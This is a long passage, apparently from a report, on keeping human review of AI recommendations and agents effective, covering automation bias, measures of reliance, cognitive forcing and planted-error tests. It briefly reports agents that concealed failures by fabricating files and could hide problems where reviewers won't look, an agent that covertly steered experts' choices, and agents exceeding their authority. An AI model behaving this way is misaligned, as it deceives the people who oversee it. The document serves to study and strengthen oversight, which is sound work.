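| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
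| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. According to the German news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. No participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's preferences.

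On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The 86 per cent overstates the agent's influence a little, because some people would have chosen that option anyway. Let p be the share of people who chose option A when the agent favoured A, and q the share who chose A when it favoured B. Since the coin was fair, the share who agreed with the agent is

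½·p + ½·(1 − q) = ½ + ½·(p − q).

The trial estimated p − q at 72 percentage points, which means people's choices matched the agent's in about 86 per cent of decisions. If nobody chose an option just because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined 72 per cent of the decisions. In the other 28 per cent, people would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured, and half of these choices matched the agent's by chance.

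The agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77 per cent of decisions, and in 39 per cent the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also changed the minds of participants who had already taken a side. They switched 60 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

The result for the final recommendation was weaker. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred, so the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The agent's preference also made people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but this was not significant either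 (p = 0.110). With only 50 participants, the trial cannot establish whether either effect is real.

The agent may have influenced the recommendation earlier, through the analysis. The researchers could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations using only the options the coin flips had favoured on the four analytical decisions, compared with 61 per cent if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it should be repeated with new participants. If the result holds up, institutions that reserve only the last decision for a person may need to reserve earlier ones too.

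Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. This division of labour can leave important decisions to Claude, even though it sounds sensible. For example, the choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost looks like a question of how to do the analysis, but it can determine whether a programme survives.

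### What people say about their own decisions

After the task, participants remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

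People can misjudge what influenced their decisions even without AI. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally, but the students admitted it, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement. An agency that asks its officers whether they decide for themselves may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

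Being persuaded by a good argument is different from giving up a decision, but the trial cannot show which happened, as Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge. Both options were defensible, so nobody made a mistake by following the agent. However, participants usually chose whichever option the agent argued for, so it is hard to credit their choices to their own weighing of the two. They might have weighed the options more if the agent had presented the other side, which it rarely did.

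The design has other limits. The agent had instructions to take a side, the study used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An agent without instructions to take a side might push less, but it would not be neutral, because it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs in a separate check. This could matter more when many organisations use the same model.

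*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans.

The same article gives the comparison most favourable to the agent. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55 per cent of analyses by people who worked without AI and 6 per cent of those by people who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The people who worked without AI had chosen to do so, so they may have differed in skill or motivation, and the coin flips do not bear on this comparison. Still, the gap is large, and an organisation could reasonably accept the agent's influence on defensible choices in return for far fewer serious errors, but it should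 not then describe the result as an independent human judgement.

### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who lacks the evidence to decide can leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less likely to do this. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six obscure questions about films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

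In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. The figures were then 44 and 3 per cent.

The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the second and third experiments, participants had to request the AI's answer, while in the fourth it appeared automatically. (The numbering counts the first experiment and its repetition as one.)

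| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment helped people resist bad advice. In the third experiment, it reduced the average number of times people consulted the AI from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. In all three, it raised the share of correct answers among people with AI. But it did little to get people to say "I don't know" again. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with AI got 14 per cent of answers right, declined 7 per cent and got the other 79 per cent wrong. Declining cost nothing under the payment rule, but these results meant an average loss of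 6.5 cents a question, compared with 0.7 cents for people without AI.

The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 among people who had no AI and 75.9 among people who had it, although those with AI gave far fewer correct answers. Some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was almost always wrong, following it cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool in the experiment was unreliable, but participants had no reason to expect that. The researchers found that several leading models often answered most of the questions correctly, so a person who had used those models might reasonably have trusted the answer on the screen. Nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is usually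 right. The stakes were also small, and the researchers didn't record whether people checked the answers elsewhere.

If a benefits office's form offers only "approve" and "reject", the agency can't see when officers think a file has too little evidence to decide. Adding a "not enough evidence" option lets the agency compare how often officers choose it with and without a recommendation on the screen. If they choose it much less often when they see a recommendation, that would suggest they are relying on the recommendation to decide cases the file doesn't settle.

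### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied these effects in aviation long before chatbots existed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. All the students could read the instruments, which were always right, while the aid was only usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Failures to respond to such events are errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its advice when their instruments and training contradicted it.

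Automation bias covers both errors. Complacency is the habit of monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working. An officer who never opens the bank records because the score is usually right is complacent. If she opens them, sees that the claimant told the truth and suspends the payment anyway, she shows automation bias. Both can lead to the same wrong decision, but a log of which files she opened would distinguish them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Complacency was worse when other tasks competed for a person's attention, as sixty waiting files do, and training did not easily remove it.

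A recent trial shows how hard it can be to notice that a system has got worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes the trial, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. An AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to 58 per cent. Only 12.5 per cent of them remarked unprompted that the AI had deteriorated, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

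In the last stage, the AI was wrong every time, so physicians who got 58 per cent right were rejecting its answer more often than not. But most didn't conclude that the AI was faulty, so they kept considering advice they should have ignored. Physicians who had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better. The AI's failure was much more abrupt than most real ones, and 38 per cent of participants were still in training. The researchers also deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and saw in the last stage.

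Skill does not guarantee protection against over-reliance. The Transmitter also mentions a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the aid. Six people are too few to support a general rule about experts, but an agency should test its best staff too, since they have the most judgement to lose.

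### When people reject good advice

Other experiments found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts and let them base their pay on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Research also finds that people undervalue advice in general. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review which found that people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's.

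Under-reliance occurs outside laboratories too, as the bail judges showed when they overruled an algorithm that did better than most of them.

These findings are compatible with automation bias because the situations differ. In the forecasting experiments, people saw the model's mistakes, whereas most of the doctors apparently didn't notice the AI's. A judge may also have strong views about bail, whereas few people have a settled opinion about a cartoon turtle. People probably reject systems they have seen fail and follow those whose failures they can't see, though no single experiment here tested this directly. The same person may do both at different times. An officer could approve scores without question for a year, then distrust all of them after a newspaper reports a wrongful suspension. An agency therefore cannot assume that its staff will tend to follow a system or that they will tend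 to reject it.

### Measuring reliance

Measuring reliance requires cases whose right answers are known. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Because each question has only two possible answers, a reviewer who rejects a wrong output ends up with the right one. Three reviewers check the outputs. The first accepts all of them. The second accepts 72 of the 80 right outputs and 6 of the 20 wrong ones. The third also accepts 78 outputs, but picks them almost at random.

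| Reviewer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Acceptance rate | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Second | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78% | 10% | 30% | 86 |
| Third | 62 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 78% | 22.5% | 80% | 66 |

The table gives under-reliance as a share of the right outputs and over-reliance as a share of the wrong ones. The second reviewer scores 86 because she accepts 72 right outputs and corrects 14 wrong ones. The third has the same acceptance rate but scores 20 points lower. With this system, a reviewer who accepts 78 outputs could score anything from 58, if she accepts all 20 wrong ones, to 98, if she accepts none of them.

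Acceptance rates are popular because they can be recorded automatically, without anyone knowing the right answers. A rate of 99 per cent does not prove rubber-stamping, because if the system is right 99 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer would also accept 99 per cent of its outputs. A lower rate, such as 78 per cent, does not prove careful review either.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same objection to studies that record only how often people agree with an AI. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Only 22 of 729 search results met its criteria, which included measuring appropriate reliance objectively. Only two of these used participants with relevant expertise, so there is little evidence about the professionals who review such systems at work.

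Small tests can also mislead. If reviewers accept 6 of 20 wrong outputs, the measured over-reliance rate is 30 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 52 per cent. To get a reliable figure, an agency needs many cases in which the system was wrong. If such cases are rare, the agency will have to look for them or construct them.

Over-reliance and under-reliance still do not show how much the system influenced the reviewer, because she may have reached the same answer without it. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed deal with this by recording people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. Suppose the second reviewer also answers before and after seeing the system's output. In the 80 cases where the system is right, she first gets 60 right and 20 wrong, then changes 12 of her wrong answers after seeing its output. In the 20 cases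 where the system is wrong, she first gets 16 right and 4 wrong, then changes 2 of her right answers to wrong ones.

Her score rises from 76 to 86. Of the 78 outputs she accepts, 64 match what she had already written, so the system changes only 14 of her answers. They initially disagree in 36 cases, so she follows the system in 39 per cent of their disagreements. A reviewer who always defers would follow it in all 36. The share of disagreements in which the reviewer follows the system is a better measure of real authority than the acceptance rate, because it excludes cases where the two already agreed.

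The agency must record the officer's first answer before showing them the score. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* describes child-welfare caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who were tempted to adjust their own risk estimates to match the model's. An estimate adjusted this way would look like independent agreement. Writing down a first answer may make officers think harder than they normally do, so the test may make their judgement look better than it usually is.

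### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

These measures also help explain the control problem, the tendency of people supervising a reliable but imperfect system to become complacent, rely on it too much or hesitate to contradict it. Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the human operator, who has to deal with whatever the system cannot. But people can watch closely for only about half an hour when very little happens. People who only supervise also lose practice at the work, and they may be unable to judge the output, especially if the institution automated the decision because human judgement was inadequate.

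Let a be the system's accuracy, u the reviewer's under-reliance and o her over-reliance. In yes-or-no cases, her final accuracy is

a·(1 − u) + (1 − a)·(1 − o).

A reviewer improves on a system only if she corrects more wrong outputs than she rejects right ones. This means (1 − a)·(1 − o) > a·u, where a is the system's accuracy, o is over-reliance (the share of wrong outputs she accepts) and u is under-reliance (the share of right outputs she rejects). With 10 per cent under-reliance and 30 per cent over-reliance, she improves on any system that is less than 87.5 per cent accurate. If she reviews a system that is 98 per cent accurate and her rates stay the same, the final accuracy is only 89.6 per cent. To do better than that system without changing her over-reliance, she would have to reject fewer than about 1.4 per cent of its right outputs. She would probably become less suspicious of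 a more accurate system, which would reduce under-reliance but also let a larger share of its errors through.

One response is to avoid having people only monitor a system in high-stakes work unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a skilled person. When the system is that accurate, complacency does less harm because there are fewer errors to miss. Otherwise, a simpler and more dependable tool that keeps people involved may be the better choice. This is a sensible starting point, but accuracy treats all errors as equal. With the 98 per cent system, the second reviewer catches 1.4 errors in every 100 cases and wrongly rejects 9.8 correct outputs. She is still worth having if each error she catches would have done more than seven times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That may well be true if a rejection only sends the file to a colleague, while a missed error leaves a family without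 income.

Research on the control problem also finds that people are more vigilant with unreliable systems, which seems to conflict with the heart-sound trial. But the physicians had started with a system that was 90 per cent reliable, and may have formed their opinion of it then. Low reliability keeps people alert only if they notice it, and institutions may also fail to notice it. Washington, D.C., began using a risk assessment system in 2004, but no one successfully challenged it in court for 14 years, partly because people had long assumed it had been rigorously validated.

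### When no answer is uniquely right

Over-reliance and under-reliance are undefined when competent people could reasonably choose either option. An agency can still measure the system's influence, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did, by randomly varying the recommendation and comparing the decisions.

Suppose the benefits agency takes 200 closed files that experienced officers consider borderline. It shows officers the files with a recommendation attached, selecting half at random to carry a recommendation to suspend payment and the rest a recommendation to continue it. Officers suspend payment in 80 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. The recommendation has shifted the suspension rate by 50 percentage points, plus or minus about 12, which means that the decision depended on the recommendation in roughly half of these cases.

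The test should use closed files, because randomising recommendations on live claims would expose people to arbitrary suspensions. Officers should know that the agency runs such tests, even if they don't know which files are test files. The agency can run the same test on earlier steps, such as which documents the system puts at the top of the file or which period of income it examines, because the effects in the Anthropic trial were clearest before the final recommendation.

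Other measures need no randomisation. If officers record a first view, the agency can compare how often they change it when the system disagrees and when it agrees. It can also count how often they ask for the case against a recommendation. Written reasons are less useful on their own, because an officer can repeat the system's argument and sincerely believe it is her own. Turner suggests a more demanding standard for analysts, who should be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternative. An officer could do the same for a few borderline files each month, without the system's summary in front of her.

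A shift of 50 points does not show that officers decide badly, since either answer was acceptable in every file. If the system's recommendations are consistent, claimants may benefit. But in that case the agency has a policy on borderline claims that nobody openly adopted, and the letters sent in an officer's name present the choice as hers, though the system made it about half the time.

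## Designing human review that catches errors

If an agency's officers approve whatever the system recommends, the agency can either admit that the system makes the decisions or change how the officers review its recommendations. Telling officers to pay more attention probably won't be enough, because people become less vigilant when they monitor a system that is usually right, even if they intend to stay alert. The agency has more control over how much material officers see, how long they have to review it, and what happens to them when they reject a recommendation.

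### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the competence to recognise a wrong answer, information that does not come from the system she is checking, enough time to use it, the power to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. An officer with an hour for each file and full access to bank records will still approve bad suspensions if her manager counts every refusal against her.

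Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people can intervene usefully only if they know what an agent can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and can direct it. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The builders of the systems they observed had mostly provided ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, which are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

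One of the laboratory's tasks was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, so a reviewer who checked only the answer would have passed it. When the team examined the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly's data for the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. To catch the error, the team needed both a record of the steps and a reviewer who knew the laboratory's method.

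Qualified people still miss errors when nothing prompts them to check another source. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawyer's filing that cited court decisions that did not exist. The lawyer and the judge could both have looked the cases up, but the trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later threw out.

Reviewers depend on their employer for the time and power to catch errors. Passi and Singh want organisations to name who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or require it to run again, and to treat review as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload. Without these measures, the reviewer becomes what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures she could not prevent. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, such as a daily quota of cleared files.

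### How AI agents strain reviewers

Agents produce far more for a reviewer to read than a program that returns a score. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read.

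Speed makes review harder, because the agent may change its plan while the reviewer is still reading about the last one. Many people don't try to keep up. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work and found that they rarely watched the agents run and mostly checked the results instead. This was partly sensible, since they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Most of the developers worked for one large technology company, and the interviews took place in summer 2025, so practice may have changed.

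Agents can also produce work that a reviewer lacks the skill to evaluate. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced programmer who uses an agent to write code in a language she doesn't know. She can get working code but is poorly placed to judge it.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission requests after approving many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that had access to files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

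People who are careful in one kind of review aren't necessarily careful in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. The developers described their own habits, so the results may make them look more careful than they are.

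Even when no manager is watching, an agent's user has a further reason not to refuse, because she wants the task finished and every refusal delays it.

### Where to spend the time

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them wrong. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 167 hours. At that speed, reviewers might catch 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturn 2 per cent of the 9,500 correct outputs. They would then correct 150 errors but create 190 new ones, leaving 540 wrong outputs, 40 more than with no review.

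In the same 167 hours, the reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 2,000 cases. Suppose these cases contain 300 of the errors, and the reviewers now catch 80 per cent of them while still overturning 2 per cent of the right outputs. They miss 60 errors in the cases they check and all 200 in the other cases, and they create 34 new ones (2 per cent of 1,700), for a total of 294.

| Review | Hours | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors at the end |
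|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One minute on every case | 167 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| Five minutes on 2,000 risky cases | 167 | 240 | 34 | 294 |
| Five minutes on 2,000 random cases | 167 | 80 | 38 | 458 |
| Five minutes on every case | 833 | 400 | 190 | 290 |

The gain depends mainly on picking out the risky cases. In the example, a fifth of the cases contain three-fifths of the errors. A random 2,000 cases would contain only about 100 errors, and reviewers would correct 80 of them, fewer than with the one-minute checks. The total number of errors after review would still be below 540, but only because reviewers would overturn fewer correct outputs.

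Checking every case for five minutes takes five times as long as checking only the risky ones and removes only four more errors. The other 8,000 cases contain 200 errors, and reviewers would correct 160 of them but create 156 new ones. Review helps only if it corrects more errors than it creates. For the one-minute checks, that requires more than 6.25 per cent of outputs to be wrong (0.02 / (0.30 + 0.02)). For the five-minute checks, the threshold is about 2.4 per cent, just below the 2.5 per cent error rate among the less risky cases.

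These figures give equal weight to the harm from a missed error and the harm from a wrongly overturned output. Ignoring the cost of the reviewers' time, the one-minute checks would be worthwhile if a missed error did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned output (190 divided by 150). An agency could also reduce the harm from mistaken objections by having a colleague check each objection before acting on it.

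The example also assumes that reviewers work equally well however many errors they expect to find, which may be wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts, 30 per cent of which contained a planted error. When the researchers told it that only 3 per cent did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. The test involved no human reviewers, but people who have seen few errors may well check less too.

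Agencies can look for risky cases by their stakes, by unusual features, or by disagreement between two systems. Judging risk by how confident or tidy an output looks is dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, and they warn that an agent that can predict what a reviewer will skip could leave its problems there. A random sample guards against this because nobody can predict which cases it will include. If the agency moved 200 of its 2,000 checks from the risky group to a random sample of the rest, the total would rise from 294 to about 314, but the agency would learn over time whether the cases it considers safe really are.

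A simulation of American food-assistance payments also supports checking some unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) varied the share of detectable errors that an AI flags from 60 to 100 per cent. When reviewers checked only flagged cases, 17 to 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When they also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 to 27 met it, and the result depended less on the share of errors the AI flagged.

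### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept a system's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, then chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In one design, people recorded their own answer first and could then revise it. In another, they saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups had either no AI or an AI that showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately.

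| Result for the first choice | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people did better with forcing than without it, but still much worse than people who had no AI. Overall scores were almost the same with and without forcing, which implies that people with forcing also rejected some good suggestions. This trade-off could be worthwhile in an office where wrong approvals do more harm than wrong refusals.

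The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment cannot show whether it is better for people to record their own view first or to get help only when they ask for it. Offering help only on request will do little if people always ask. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants who had to request the AI's answer did so for more than five out of six questions.

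Evidence from professional settings is less encouraging. Physicians in the heart-sound trial did no better when they had to form their own view first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

AI agents often show a plan before they act. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about such plans with 214 people. Some questions asked what each step assumed, and others asked what would happen if a step changed. People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the "what if" questions, but they did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions. After adjusting for differences between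 people and tasks, the group asked about assumptions was less likely to judge the work correctly than the group asked no questions. The paper recommends questions about assumptions, which is more than these results support.

Recording a first view is still worthwhile for some decisions because the agency needs it to measure how often the system changes people's minds. The agency should not assume that recording it will also improve the decisions.

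### Explanations and the case for the other option

An explanation helps a reviewer if it makes checking an answer easier than doing the work herself. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they did this. Otherwise, an explanation may just make the answer more persuasive.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* when they tried to improve the record that a web-browsing agent leaves. In their first study, participants completed a task about aquarium prices 12 times and got a wrong answer ten times. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent had estimated a youth ticket price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

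The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They were right in 77 per cent of cases with the new display and 73 per cent with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. They were also slightly faster and more confident, especially when they accepted a wrong answer, where their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. These figures are rough because the study was so small, but a row of green ticks could plausibly make reviewers more confident in wrong answers, particularly when the ticks are based on the agent's mistaken account of what it did.

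The biology laboratory had better evidence for one task, in which an agent had to work out when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. This check took a glance and did not rely on the agent's account of its work, but it would miss some errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that mixed them up could attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look normal. A benefits agency could look for similar quick checks, such as comparing the dates of a claimant's supposed earnings with the dates on her redundancy letter.

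Another option is to show reviewers the case for both answers. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied less on wrong advice when the AI explained why it preferred one option to a plausible alternative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents offer several options at important steps, but give no figures for how this affects errors. The agent in the Anthropic trial rarely presented the other side and people mostly followed it, so a trial that varied only whether the agent presented both sides would be useful.

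### Planted errors

An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding files with known faults to the queue and counting how many they find. It then removes the files they missed before those affect anyone. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues propose that when a reviewer misses planted errors, the employer should offer a break, a change of task or retraining. They cite the research on baggage screening but no trial with AI agents.

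*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, in the work AI agents do inside the companies that develop them. Automated monitors already do most of the reviewing there and pass possible problems to people. The test would measure the share of flaws that get past both. According to the paper, nobody has yet run such a test of the human reviewers or shared its results publicly.

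A few precautions would make the results more useful:

- The files should include right outputs that look suspicious, since an agency also needs to know how often reviewers overturn good work.
- Some of the faults should be omissions. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of clinical summaries written by language models, in which 1.47 per cent of cases contained invented material and 3.45 per cent left something out.
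- Planted errors should be rare, because reviewers who meet them often may become more alert than they would be in normal work.
- The agency should judge teams before individuals, because one reviewer will meet too few planted errors to give a reliable rate.

### Batches, rotation and separate reviewers

An agent can finish a coherent piece of work and show all the changes together instead of asking permission for each step. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review because related actions are easier to judge side by side. The developer survey offers some indirect support. Developers who inspected lists of changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, though they may have been more careful anyway. Batches can also grow too big, and 55 per cent of developers found large changes, or changes spread over many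 files, difficult to review. Batch review only suits work that someone can undo, because the agent has already acted by the time anyone looks.

Rules set in advance can also reduce the number of requests, for instance by letting an agent read one folder but never delete from it. These rules need occasional review too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test with simulated users in which a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one, and another in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when instructions were ambiguous.

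Rotation moves people between reviewing and other work before they tire. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks, and shifts for long or high-stakes tasks, like the limits on duty hours for airline crews. They base these proposals on older research about attention and automation, and report no trials with AI agents. An agency could easily test whether its staff need rotation by comparing how many planted errors they catch in the first and fourth hours of a session. If there is no difference, it doesn't need to rotate them.

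Role separation means that the reviewer does not gain from approval. A manager whose budget depends on suspending payments should not review suspensions, and a developer with a deadline is a poor judge of whether her own agent's code is ready. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how much this helps. The argument for it is still fairly strong, because it removes a reason to approve bad work and does not depend on the reviewer staying alert. However, an outsider knows less about the case, so she needs more time or better records.

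### What review costs the reviewers

People tend to dislike designs that slow them down. In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions. The people who most liked or trusted a system also tended to do worst when its advice was wrong. In the study of plans, participants found the "what if" questions more helpful than those about assumptions, but accepted more faulty work after answering the "what if" questions. An organisation that chooses its review software by staff preference may therefore choose badly. But if it ignores complaints, staff may bypass the software, as the users who switched on automatic approval did.

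Reviewing is also tiring. In the developer survey, 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. An employer that cuts staff to match the reduced workload may leave too few people to supervise the agents.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or disagree with the agent less often as they tire. They also introduce two new measures that they have not tested: whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's output becomes easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They acknowledge that all this tracking is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to rate or discipline staff.

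Staff who fear that will try to look good on the measure. If the agency records how long a file stays open, an officer can leave it open without reading it. If the agency expects a certain number of refusals, she can refuse a few sound recommendations, which harms claimants and makes her look independent. Planted errors are harder to game because she has to find them, though colleagues may warn each other about them. It would help to report results only for teams, delete individual records after a short time and agree in writing that nobody will use them to decide pay or dismissal. These limits would make it harder to deal with one careless reviewer, but getting more accurate data may justify them.

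### Whether human review is worth the investment

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers will adapt to agents. Some people think they will, as most people learned not to believe everything a search engine finds. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their faults. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites records of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. That looks like adaptation, since they may have been saving their attention for moments that mattered. In the paper's own survey, however, knowing about the danger did not seem to make people check more carefully. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved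 some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

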